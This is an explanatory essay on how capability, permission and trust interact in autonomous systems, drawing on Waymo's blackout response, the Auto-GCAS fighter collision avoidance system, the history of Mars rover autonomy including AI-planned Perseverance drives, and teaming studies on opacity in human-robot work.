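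City officials were asking residents to stay off the streets during the outage, so Waymo restricted its cars further. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it announced a fleet-wide update that would give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency workers. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company was rolling out the update in early January 2026.

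Waymo's update changes both what its cars can do and what they are allowed to do. A car that knows the whole district has lost power has better evidence about why a light is dark, and should need fewer checks. In its statement, Waymo does not compare how often cars made mistakes at dark junctions with and without the old checks, so it does not show that those checks were excessive.

### An aircraft that takes control from its pilot

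The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet without waiting for the pilot's approval, because a jet diving towards a hillside, unlike a taxi, cannot stop while it waits. The system is meant for pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness under high acceleration. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

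Earlier systems only warned the pilot. According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), these systems gave so many needless warnings that pilots turned them off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond to a warning. A military review in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite many new warning systems.

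Auto-GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path, and compares that path with the ground nearby. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the acceleration of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers required the system first to do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, then to avoid interfering with the mission, and only then to prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because pilots can switch the system off if they find it too annoying, and then it cannot save anyone.

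To define a nuisance, the engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the engineers could tell whether each pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The results showed that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would just clear the ground, but would consider an earlier one a nuisance.

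These 1.5 seconds, or 375 metres of flight at 250 metres per second, also limit how inaccurate the system can be. If the map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted manoeuvre are uncertain, the system has to start its recovery earlier to be safe. If those uncertainties required a margin of 2 seconds, the aircraft would pull up half a second too soon for its pilots, and the engineers would have to improve the map or sensors before anyone would accept the system.

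Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the Air Force's collision avoidance system, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of slides on air safety. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about what had shaped their trust. The most important factor was that the system avoided false alarms, and the pilots became much more accepting once the designers had dealt with that worry. They also trusted the system more because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because it pulled up the way they had learned in training. They could also anticipate a pull-up, because two arrows on their display move together as it approaches.

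The people who built and tested Auto-GCAS generally accepted a high level of automation. When Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers for the highest acceptable level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, 80 per cent chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then informs the person. In the companion study of test pilots, 65 per cent chose the same level. They accepted this for one manoeuvre lasting a few seconds, so their answers are little evidence of whether they would let a computer fly the rest of the mission.

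The engineers described their early attitude as "healthy skepticism" and withheld trust until test data showed that the system worked as intended. Pilots had good reason to do the same, because the system they first resisted was much less capable than the one they later accepted. Development began in 1984 with a version that used a radar altimeter and worked in only a limited range of flight conditions. The digital map came in the early 1990s and the nuisance tests in 1997. A lack of money and priority also caused some of the 30-year wait, so pilots' distrust doesn't fully explain it.

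In 2003 the Secretary of Defense helped to end the wait by ordering the services to halve their accidents. The later review concluded that fighter aircraft could meet this goal only with Auto-GCAS. The order made commanders more accountable for crashes that happened without the system. Similarly, a manager who fears blame for a robot's mistakes may give it more authority if she is also held accountable for the floods it could have prevented.

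In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots from ordinary squadrons during the first year of a field study. These pilots had also generally received Auto-GCAS well, though some factors reduced their trust. Like the work with test pilots, the study relied on interviews, so it helps explain why pilots came to trust the system but does not measure how much their trust rose.

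Pilots can trust a system too much, even one with as little authority as Auto-GCAS. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and might even use the arrows on its display to judge how low they can go. The designers intended the system to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crashes seen in the past, but they assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, and new habits could cause other kinds of crashes.

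The highest published count is 12 F-16s and 13 pilots saved, on the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so the difference may only mean that one is older. The 2017 slides listed four saves. These numbers are strong evidence that the system's authority has been worth granting, but they count only its successes. A squadron deciding whether to leave it on would also want to know how often it pulled up needlessly and how many aircraft hit the ground while it was working.

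## What do planetary rovers show about capability and permission?

Bradshaw and colleagues attribute NASA's tight control of the early Mars rovers to distrust and fear of a costly failure. The engineers who drove the rovers have since published speeds, distances and the reasons for their choices, which can be used to test this explanation.

If engineers limited their use of the self-driving software mainly because they distrusted it, they would have left it off even where it could have taken a rover further. If the software was just too slow, they would have used it wherever people could not plan a safe route, and much more once they had a faster computer.

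### Driving without a joystick

A radio signal takes between 8 and 42 minutes to reach Mars and return. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) explains how this delay affected the driving of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that landed in January 2004. With a 20-minute round trip, an operator who waited for a new picture after every move could make only six moves in two hours. Soviet controllers could steer their Lunokhod rovers live in the 1970s, covering more than 40 kilometres, because those rovers were on the Moon, where the delay is short.

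The Mars team usually sent one set of commands on the morning of each Martian day, or sol. At the end of the sol, the rover returned images and data, which the team used to plan the next sol. Nobody on Earth could watch a drive as it happened or step in if it went wrong. NASA could manage a rover closely only by writing a detailed plan in advance, which the rover then carried out alone.

A rover on a fixed route still had some authority. Its software could check readings such as tilt, suspension angles and motor current eight times a second, and it stopped the rover if a reading passed a limit. It could also reject a command from Earth that appeared too risky. But it could not choose a different route unless the team had switched on a mode that allowed this.

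### Three ways to drive

In directed driving, which engineers also called "blind" driving, people on Earth studied stereo images of the ground, chose a path and wrote out the movements. The rover estimated its position by counting wheel turns and did not examine the ground ahead.

Visual odometry measures how far a rover has really moved. The rover takes a pair of images, drives no more than about 60 centimetres and takes another pair. Software then works out the movement from how rocks and other features have shifted between the two pairs. This shows when the wheels are slipping, but it does not detect obstacles.

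AutoNav, the hazard-avoidance software, uses stereo images to build a map of the ground in 20-centimetre squares. At each square, it fits a flat disc, slightly wider than the rover, to the surface. It scores the disc for tilt, roughness and the height of any step, and gives the square the worst of the three scores. It then compares 96 possible paths, favouring safe squares and the direction of the goal. If no path scores well enough, it examines the ground in the opposite direction, and it ends the drive if that is no better.

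| Mode on Spirit and Opportunity | What the rover worked out for itself | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Directed driving | Whether to stop or refuse a command | 124 metres per hour |
| AutoNav | Which ground was safe and which way to go | 36 on safe ground, about 10 among obstacles |
| Visual odometry | How far it had really moved | 10 |
| AutoNav with visual odometry | All of these | 6 |

The rovers drove slowly because dozens of tasks shared a 20 MHz processor, which often needed two or three minutes to process one pair of images.

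Drivers could combine the modes, as they did for Spirit's 436th sol, on steep ground. They commanded 1.5 metres of directed driving, 0.5 metres in which the rover would move only if its software found the path safe, 19 metres with visual odometry and 10.5 metres with AutoNav.

### Slow software or distrust?

Energy and temperature typically limited Spirit and Opportunity to 1.5 to 2 hours of driving per sol. On firm, level plains, people could usually plan a directed drive of up to about 70 metres from the images. Beyond that distance, they could not reliably make out dangerous rocks, and a slight rise could hide several metres of ground.

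Suppose a rover has two hours to drive and its planners can see 70 metres of safe ground. A directed drive alone would cover those 70 metres in 34 minutes and then end. AutoNav alone would cover between 20 and 72 metres in the two hours. If the rover drives the first 70 metres as directed and uses AutoNav for the remaining 86 minutes, it adds between 14 and 52 metres, for a total of between 84 and 122 metres.

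Biesiadecki and colleagues describe this combination as the fastest way to drive the rovers, and it became standard on the plains. Planners who trusted AutoNav completely would have made the same choice, because using it on ground they could already see would only have reduced the distance covered. Directed driving took more work on Earth. In the first months, engineers often needed up to 10 hours to plan a drive of 20 to 40 metres, though later they could often plan more than 100 metres in 2 to 4 hours. But the rover's time was usually the tighter limit on distance.

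The team also relied on AutoNav where mistakes were hardest to foresee. The engineers would hardly have saved it for ground they could not check if they had expected it to hit rocks. On sol 109, Spirit had to drive past a horizon 50 metres away into an area its planners had never seen, and AutoNav steered it around large rocks. Opportunity once drove 106 metres under direction and then 284 metres autonomously over three sols. By May 2005, AutoNav had guided the two rovers safely for more than 2,700 metres.

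Planners limited the rover's use of AutoNav on slopes. Wheels slip there, so the rover needed visual odometry, and adding AutoNav roughly doubled the driving time. Planners therefore marked the hazards they could see as "keep-out zones" and let the rover correct its own course between them.

AutoNav could also detect only the shape of the ground, so it recognized rocks and drops but not loose sand, which was often the greater danger. Even people could not always predict how much a rover would slip. Spirit once made no forward progress on a 16-degree slope, but a few metres further on it slipped only 20 per cent on a 19-degree slope that looked the same.

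However, people could learn from a single bad experience. After a potato-sized rock jammed in one of Spirit's wheels, the team spent a week getting it out. More than 100 sols later, the rover reached similar ground, and the planners told it to check for slip and stop if it became bogged down. It stopped, and the images showed two more rocks that could have jammed its wheels. Changing the flight software to handle a new kind of terrain would have taken months to a year.

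Human judgement failed too. Opportunity had crossed many sandy ripples without trouble, but on sol 446 it buried its wheels more than halfway in one, and its planners spent weeks dealing with the problem. They had generalized from a long run of successes, much as people do when they over-trust a robot.

Biesiadecki and colleagues worked on the rovers, so they may have been more willing to attribute the low use of autonomy to a slow processor than to their colleagues' distrust. They don't report how many drives each reason decided, so readers can't calculate what share of the low use came from distrust. But the speeds alone are enough to explain the standard practice on the plains.

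The evidence of excessive caution is stronger for Sojourner, the small rover that landed in 1997 and was the first spacecraft able to drive itself. Biesiadecki and colleagues, citing *Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* (Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues, 1998), report that the rover's team greatly underused this ability, partly because they were cautious in general. Technical limits also played a part. According to Morrison and Nguyen, in *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*, Sojourner ran on a 1970s-era microprocessor and had little electrical power and a slow link to Earth.

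Bradshaw and colleagues' account of distrust therefore fits Sojourner better than Spirit and Opportunity. Their point about the consequences of failure applies to all three, since nobody can repair a rover on Mars. When the possible loss is large, a rover needs a higher success rate before it is worth giving it freedom.

The same article also argues that people have a role in such missions beyond making up for the machines' current limits. Driving on Mars supports this. A rover can take dense measurements of the few metres in front of it, but people are better at recognizing sand and planning around a dead end. Even when AutoNav was on, planners typically chose waypoints (points the rover had to pass through) that kept it away from the worst ground.

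### A faster computer

Later rovers offer a rough test of the explanation based on speed. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had an improved version of the same kind of software but still drove itself at only about 20 metres per hour according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, has a second main processor and a chip that speeds up image processing, so it can plan the next part of a drive while its wheels are turning.

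| Rover | Speed when driving itself | Share of distance driven autonomously |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 10 to 36 metres per hour | About 5 per cent of 45.2 km |
| Curiosity | About 20 | About 6 per cent |
| Perseverance | About 93 on average | 75 per cent of 42.3 km, or over 90 per cent on a broader count |

*Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that Opportunity's software evaluated 2.4 kilometres in 14 years, and Opportunity's share is based on that distance. Curiosity's share comes from a secondary report, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (Robotics Center, 2026). The Perseverance figures run to December 2025 and come from *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

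Curiosity is the most informative of the three. When it landed, NASA already had years of experience with AutoNav on Mars. If the main obstacle had been a lack of trust that experience could fix, Curiosity should have driven itself much more than Opportunity did. But it did almost the same share of its driving autonomously, and its speed was almost the same too. The share rose only with Perseverance, which no longer had to slow down to drive itself. By December 2025, Perseverance had averaged about 93 metres per hour when avoiding hazards autonomously and 82 when following a path from Earth. On Spirit and Opportunity, directed driving had been between 3 and 12 times as fast as autonomous driving. The Perseverance figures do not show that autonomy is faster on the same ground, because planners may keep directed driving for short or awkward moves.

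Perseverance's software and mission plan changed as well as its computer. The software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, and the plan includes long drives between sampling sites. *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* (Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 campaign to reach an ancient river delta more than 5 kilometres away. Scientists were anxious to get there, so the team gave priority to autonomous driving and cut back on science along the way. The same software would be less useful on a mission that stopped at every interesting rock.

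In *NASA JPL's Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, the laboratory estimates that Perseverance, using the new system, crossed a boulder field about half a kilometre wide in a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed. Its longest single-sol drive, in June 2025, covered 411.7 metres, all but about 8 of them autonomously.

A report can easily mix capability with permission, as two figures for Perseverance show. Maimone and colleagues write that the rover has done over 90 per cent of its driving autonomously, but their breakdown puts 75.3 per cent of the distance in the mode that lets the rover steer around hazards. Another 23.4 per cent was in a mode that follows the path sent from Earth and ignores the results of any image processing that is switched on.

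The higher figure probably includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but was not free to act on the map. Verma and colleagues word a similar figure carefully, writing that the team used AutoNav to "evaluate" 88 per cent of the 17.7 kilometres driven in the first Martian year. If so, the higher figure measures how often the rover assessed the ground, and the lower one measures how often it was allowed to choose its own route.

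### Limits set by people

Perseverance has not always been allowed to do everything it can. When it landed, its software would not plan a path across slopes steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of Curiosity's test rover in pure sand dunes. For three years the limit hardly mattered, because most of the crater floor was flatter. Then, for two months in the spring of 2024, steeper slopes and more closely spaced rocks prevented all autonomous driving.

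A group of engineers met to reconfigure the software. They changed command sequences, rewrote some code and raised limits such as the maximum tilt after simulations indicated that overall performance would not suffer. The old tilt limit seems to have lagged behind the rover's capability, at least on firm ground, though it was still a reasonable precaution. When the rover climbed out of the crater later that year, its planners expected little trouble on a slope of 15 to 20 degrees. The soil gave the wheels so little grip that many drives stopped early, and the rover had to take a rockier route up.

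In August 2025 Perseverance began using a software version with 14 changes to its driving and positioning functions. The team kept some new features switched off because it had not finished testing them. The rover's full-scale twin on Earth could not drive for months because engineers had removed wheel motors to test whether they would last 100 kilometres. The team also lost 25 members during the period that Maimone and colleagues cover, and because of budget cuts, NASA could replace only 40 per cent of them.

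In this case the rover had software it was not allowed to use. This was not under-reliance, because nobody yet knew whether the new features worked properly. More testers and a working twin would have been the quickest way to widen the rover's permissions.

The possible loss also affects how readily NASA changes a rover's software. Engineers sent Curiosity 13 small fixes (hot patches) in its first ten years, or about one every nine months. Perseverance has received two, or about one every 30 months. Maimone and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a requirement that Perseverance still be working when a future spacecraft arrives to collect its samples. Two of the group had led Curiosity's flight software team and written its hot-patch procedure, so a lack of expertise can't explain the greater caution.

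The team can relax a rule even when the rover's ability has got worse. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed ground so featureless that visual odometry repeatedly failed, which stopped two drives. One 75-metre stretch produced 34 failures, 42 per cent of all those in the mission up to December 2025. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual protection and required visual odometry to succeed only once every 20 metres. Failures could do little harm there because the ground was firm and the rover was designed to be able to free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

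More recently, Perseverance's uncertainty about its position has limited its range. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* reports that this uncertainty grows with distance and stopped the rover from extending its longest autonomous drive beyond 699.9 metres over three days. Permission to drive on would not have solved this, because the rover might have misjudged where it was relative to hazards that people had marked on its map.

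In February 2026 Perseverance first corrected its own position on Mars by matching its images with a map made from orbit. The calculation runs on a commercial processor that is more than 20 times as fast as the rover's main computers but has faulty memory. The team therefore accepts an answer only if two runs agree to within about 10 centimetres. On the first full attempt, one run failed and the next two gave identical results, so the rover adopted the new position. Requiring agreement is a good way to catch random memory errors, but it would not catch a mistake in the map or the method, because both runs would share it.

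### Driving, science and scheduling

A rover can have wide freedom in one function and almost none in another. In *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software*, Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006) explain that Spirit and Opportunity could move, measure their movement, interpret terrain and choose interesting targets, and that the team could give them control over each of these functions separately. The team had hardly ever let them choose targets.

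Choosing where to point a camera should be one of the safer decisions to delegate to a rover, because a bad choice only wastes an observation, while a bad route could end the mission. But scientists may gain little from delegating the choice when the rover is staying where it is, because they can examine its images overnight and choose a target themselves. Autonomous selection is more useful just after a long drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the rover's new surroundings.

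AEGIS, the target-selection software on Perseverance, analyses images on board and chooses rocks for an instrument to study without waiting for instructions. Scientists still decide what kinds of rock are worth studying but leave the choice of individual rocks to the software, which Falcone and Castelfranchi would call open delegation.

Onboard scheduling gives a rover a different kind of authority. The planner decides when to carry out activities that people have already requested, and can adapt when something takes more or less time than expected. If a drive finishes 40 minutes early, a rover with a fixed timetable waits, while one that can reschedule may start its next observation or sleep to save energy. This authority covers the order and timing of the rover's work, but not its route or scientific aims.

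People keep closer control of work that could damage the hardware, but they do not try to prevent every failure. On Perseverance, engineers distinguish a risk to the rover from a risk that an operation will stop with a fault. In July 2025 the scientists wanted to grind the surface of a small rock that seemed likely to rotate under the drill. The engineers discussed whether the rotation could harm the rover, decided that it could only cause a fault, and went ahead. The rock did move and the drill stopped, but by then it had exposed enough of the surface to study. In March, the team had tried another rock because it was scientifically interesting, even though its shape did not meet their guidelines, and the attempt failed. In both cases the team had a good idea of what could go wrong and judged that the scientific gain was worth the risk.

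Earlier missions had already let software control more than movement. NASA tested Remote Agent on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, its designers intended it for situations when a spacecraft could not wait for people on Earth, such as an urgent fault or an unexpected scientific opportunity. Engineers later handed decisions to onboard software in stages on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. The satellite was close enough to Earth to avoid the long signal delays that make such software most valuable, so engineers had a better chance of correcting a mistake while they learned what the software could do.

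Learning by stages matters in space because tests on Earth leave much uncertain. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers cannot fully reproduce space conditions on the ground, and that tests in orbit are expensive and their failures can be serious. They define autonomy in space as decision-making within limits that people delegate. They propose rating a system's technical readiness separately from the trust it has earned. Their scale, like Bradshaw and colleagues' chart, has two dimensions, but a high trust rating would still not mean that anyone had given the system permission to act.

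### Routes from a generative model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes these as the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human planners normally place the waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, Claude used orbital images and terrain-slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

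Engineers at JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover, gave the model information from years of driving. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the model built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a simulation of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

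NASA JPL and Anthropic describe the human contribution differently. NASA JPL announced that the model created the route "without the input of human route planners", using the same imagery and data that those planners rely on. Anthropic reports that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. They divided the route more precisely at one narrow corridor because images taken from the ground, which the model did not have, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic's report of these corrections is more believable because it had a commercial reason to play them down. NASA's wording may refer only to the first draft of the route.

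Either way, people approved the route before the rover received it. The model's role was close to level 3 or 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a computer proposes an action and a person decides whether to take it. The software on the rover attracted less attention but had more authority. It chose the exact path between the waypoints, and nobody on Earth could approve those choices in time. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes a tool that shows engineers why the rover preferred one path to others on the December 10 drive. A tool like this makes the rover less opaque, but engineers can use it only after the drive.

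This division of authority makes sense given the signal delay. The model worked on Earth, where people had time to inspect its plan, and doing so was a small burden compared with the possible loss of a rover. Anthropic notes that Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never moved again. If engineers had required the same approval for every turn on Mars, their rover would have spent most of the sol waiting.

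The engineers estimate that the model will halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to establish how reliable it is. As with Uber's supervised test drives, part of the success may be due to the people who were checking. To measure the model's own capability, the engineers could have reviewers mark the hazards in its unedited routes and in human planners' routes over the same ground, without telling them which are which. They could then compare the number of hazards in each.

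## Why does trust fail even when capability and freedom match?

Suppose a hospital robot and a porter share the job of delivering linen to ten wards. The robot rarely makes a mistake, so managers let it choose the order of its deliveries. The porter cannot see where it is or which ward it will visit next, so she takes sheets to a ward that it supplied ten minutes earlier. She then meets it in a narrow doorway and has to back out. The robot has done its job well and nobody has given it too much freedom, but she may still decide to leave it on its charger and do the round herself.

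The porter's problem is opacity, which Bradshaw and colleagues warn about in machines with both high capability and wide freedom. Johnson and colleagues (2012) note that Donald Norman had earlier called it "silent automation" and that David Woods and Nadine Sarter wrote of "automation surprises".

Even if the porter is right that the robot makes very few mistakes, she can't use its average success rate to predict what it will do in the next five minutes, which she needs to know to plan her own work. Opacity also makes its behaviour harder to judge. If the robot stops in a corridor to let a bed pass, she can't tell whether it is waiting or has broken down, so she may lose trust in it even though it is doing the right thing.

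### Needing help and benefiting from it

Opacity matters most when people and machines depend on each other. For example, a porter would not need to know which ward a robot would visit next if the robot made every delivery at night. Johnson and colleagues (2014) define interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that people and machines rely on to manage the dependencies in a joint activity.

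A dependency is hard if the activity cannot go ahead without it, and soft if it is optional. In an example from Johnson and colleagues (2010), a robot entering a room has a hard dependency on the door if there is only one, but a soft dependency on each door if there are two. Optional information also creates soft dependencies. A colleague might mention that she is running late, warn someone to watch their step or point out that it has started to rain. The work could continue without these remarks, so a designer who lists only what each party needs to finish the job will leave them out. Johnson and colleagues (2014) suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies, but they base this on their own observations and give no measurements.

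Getting help can create a new dependency. A blind person may rely on a guide dog to find a safe path, but she then has to direct the dog to her destination. Similarly, the linen robot makes half of the porter's deliveries, but she now needs to know which ones. Johnson and colleagues (2010) cite Christoffersen and Woods, who use the term "substitution myth" for the belief that a machine can take over a person's activity without otherwise affecting how the system works.

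Help is also useless unless the other party can accept it. A nurse who knows that a lift is out of order can save the robot a wasted trip only if the robot can receive her warning and change its route. A robot can be good at its job and free to do it yet have no way to give or receive help, so Johnson and colleagues (2010) treat support for interdependence as a third dimension, separate from self-sufficiency and self-directedness.

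The roboticist Fong, whose system Johnson and colleagues (2014) use as a starting point, built a robot that treated a person's help as optional. It asked its user questions, such as whether the objects ahead were rocks and whether it could drive through them, and decided for itself if the user didn't answer in time. During the San Francisco power cut, some of Waymo's cars waited in the street because staff could not answer their requests quickly enough. If the answers had been optional, those cars would have kept moving, but some might have entered a junction when a person would have told them to wait. Making help optional therefore works better for a robot whose mistakes do little harm.

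In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills. This seems right for machines that take on larger parts of a shared job, because they make more decisions that affect other people's work. It is less convincing for a machine that does a job by itself. For example, a better robot vacuum cleaner may need less from its owner and have little more to report.

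### Observability, predictability and directability

Johnson and colleagues (2014) identify three properties that a team needs to manage its interdependence.

| Property | Meaning | How the linen robot could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Others can see the relevant parts of a team member's status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings | A screen shows where the robot is and which wards it has supplied |
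| Predictability | Others can anticipate a team member's actions well enough to plan their own | The robot visits the wards in a fixed order or announces the next one |
| Directability | Others can influence what a team member does through commands, suggestions or warnings | The porter can send the robot to an urgent ward first |

A robot can have one of these properties without the others. If the screen shows only the robot's position, the porter can observe it but can't predict where it will turn. If the robot follows a fixed timetable that nobody can change, she can predict its movements but not direct them.

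The properties apply to people as well as machines. If the porter delivers sheets without recording it, the robot will still go to the same ward, no matter how good its own screen is. The robot needs a way to find out what she has done, and telling it shouldn't take her longer than the delivery.

Designers should aim for enough of each property to support the relationships the work requires, rather than as much as possible. Johnson and colleagues (2014) warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Suppose an operator supervises ten robots that each send a progress report every minute. If she spends six seconds on each report, reading them takes all her time. If each robot reports only when its plans change, say once every ten minutes, reading takes six seconds a minute.

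### An agent that made no mistakes

In their block-collecting experiment, Johnson and colleagues (2012) tested what happens when an error-free agent gains autonomy without this kind of support. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played a game called Blocks World for Teams, in which each student and the agent had to find blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players could not see each other or any blocks outside their current rooms. The agent remembered everything it had seen, but it told its partner only when it had finished a task.

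Every student played under four settings:

| Setting | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Each basic action, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| Combined actions | Several basic actions at once, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| Delegated search | Find a colour, or deliver one | Which room to search |
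| Full autonomy | Achieve the goal | Which room to search, and which block to look for or deliver |

Afterwards, the students ranked the settings by how demanding the agent was to work with and by how aware they had been of its current and future actions. As autonomy rose, they found the agent less demanding but were less aware of its actions. They also gave fewer commands. A Friedman test, which measures how consistently people put things in the same order, gave a statistic of 34.225 for how demanding the agent was and 49.700 for awareness. If the students had ranked the settings at random, the statistic would have exceeded 7.815 only 5 per cent of the time.

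With 24 people and four settings, each statistic could be at most 24 × (4 − 1), or 72, which would mean that everyone ranked the settings in the same order. Dividing each statistic by 72 gives 0.48 for burden and 0.69 for opacity, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The students therefore agreed more about losing track of the agent than about having less work to do. But rankings don't show how large either effect was, because someone who found full autonomy only slightly more confusing would still rank it last.

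Johnson and colleagues had predicted that the team's performance would improve with autonomy up to a point and then get worse. Average completion times followed this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). The researchers think that variation of about 160 seconds between runs hid the effect of smaller delays, such as 30 seconds of duplicated work. They also point out that full autonomy was not the fastest setting for 20 of the 24 participants (83 per cent).

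This figure is less impressive than it sounds. If the settings made no difference to speed, each of the four would be the fastest for about a quarter of participants, so full autonomy would not be the fastest for about 18 of them. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about one time in four.

Errors give a little more support to the prediction. Players lost ten boxes in the whole experiment, by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them in the wrong order. They lost five under full autonomy and three under manual control. The agent never made a mistake, so the people must have lost them. Johnson and colleagues blame the high workload for the losses under manual control and opacity for those under full autonomy. However, if losses were equally likely in every setting, at least five of the ten would still happen under full autonomy about 8 per cent of the time.

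The agent blocked its partner from entering a room far more often under full autonomy than in any other setting, which was the clearest sign of poor coordination. The two players also wasted time holding blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each. This happened almost entirely under full autonomy, the only setting in which the agent could choose a block for itself.

The agent spent much less time idle as its autonomy increased, but the team entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many boxes as before. Although the agent was busiest under full autonomy, only 17 per cent of the students said that team had performed best, while 63 per cent chose delegated search. The students also preferred delegated search when they ranked the agents by how much they would like to play with them again (Friedman statistic 22.150).

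Their reasons included being able to anticipate the agent and finding it "automatic, but still have control". Another response called the agent cleverest at this setting, although the fully autonomous agent could do more by itself. If this reaction is common, opacity may make a machine seem less competent as well as harder to work with. The remark is only weak evidence, because the researchers did not measure perceived competence or trust. Someone could trust the fully autonomous agent to find the right blocks and still prefer not to work with it.

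Because the experiment used a simple simulation and its designers deliberately removed almost all communication, it cannot show that autonomy must make a machine opaque. Full autonomy also took away the students' knowledge of the agent's next task and their control over it, so they may have disliked full autonomy for either reason. To separate these reasons, researchers could let the agent choose its own blocks but have it announce each choice. In another version, its partner could also overrule the choice.

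The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that intermediate levels of automation give people better situational awareness than full automation does, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop. A designer who chose delegated search would still need to consider what the agent should tell its partner.

The agent needed information too. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues point out in *RT4T* (2015) that it chose rooms to search without the information its human partner would have used, so it could go to a room that the person had just searched.

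### What people tell each other

The same paper describes a second Blocks World experiment, in which players could talk freely. This appears to be the pilot study that Johnson and colleagues (2010) had already reported, with twelve people in teams of two to eight and no software agents. The study therefore came before the experiment with the agent and did not test whether giving the agent more to say would fix the problem.

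In the pilot, typically about 60 per cent of the messages people chose to send each other concerned the location of blocks or the progress of a task. Players did not strictly need this information, because they could search every room themselves. When the order of the blocks was simple, people mainly shared locations and assigned tasks. As the order became more complex, progress updates became the most common messages. This makes sense, because if the red block has to arrive before the blue one, whoever is carrying the blue block wants to know when someone has picked up the red one.

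People may also exchange messages that don't help, so the share of messages is weak evidence of their value. A direct test would have the fully autonomous agent share locations and progress, and measure whether the agent then blocked fewer doorways and duplicated less work. Neither account of the pilot reports such a test.

### A science team and a rover in the Atacama Desert

In *Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction*, Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) studied opacity in the field. They observed a science team for two years as it worked remotely with a rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. They examined how the team reached "common ground" with the rover, meaning an accurate, shared understanding of its surroundings, plans and actions, and found that the obstacles to this changed with the rover's level of autonomy.

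Some misunderstandings arose because the scientists could not watch the rover carry out their commands and so lacked context. Stubbs and colleagues thought that seeing the rover in the desert would have given the scientists enough information to sort out these problems. The scientists also had trouble understanding why the rover had made certain decisions. A rover that only follows commands makes few decisions that need explaining, but a more autonomous rover makes more of them. According to Johnson and colleagues' (2010) summary of the study, transparency became the biggest problem as the rover's autonomy increased.

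The scientists' goals can make a rover's decision hard to judge. Suppose they ask for a photograph of a patch of soil that may contain lichen. A boulder is in the way, so the rover photographs the soil two metres to one side. Its navigation has worked well, but if the scientists don't know about the change, they may wrongly conclude that the patch they chose has no lichen.

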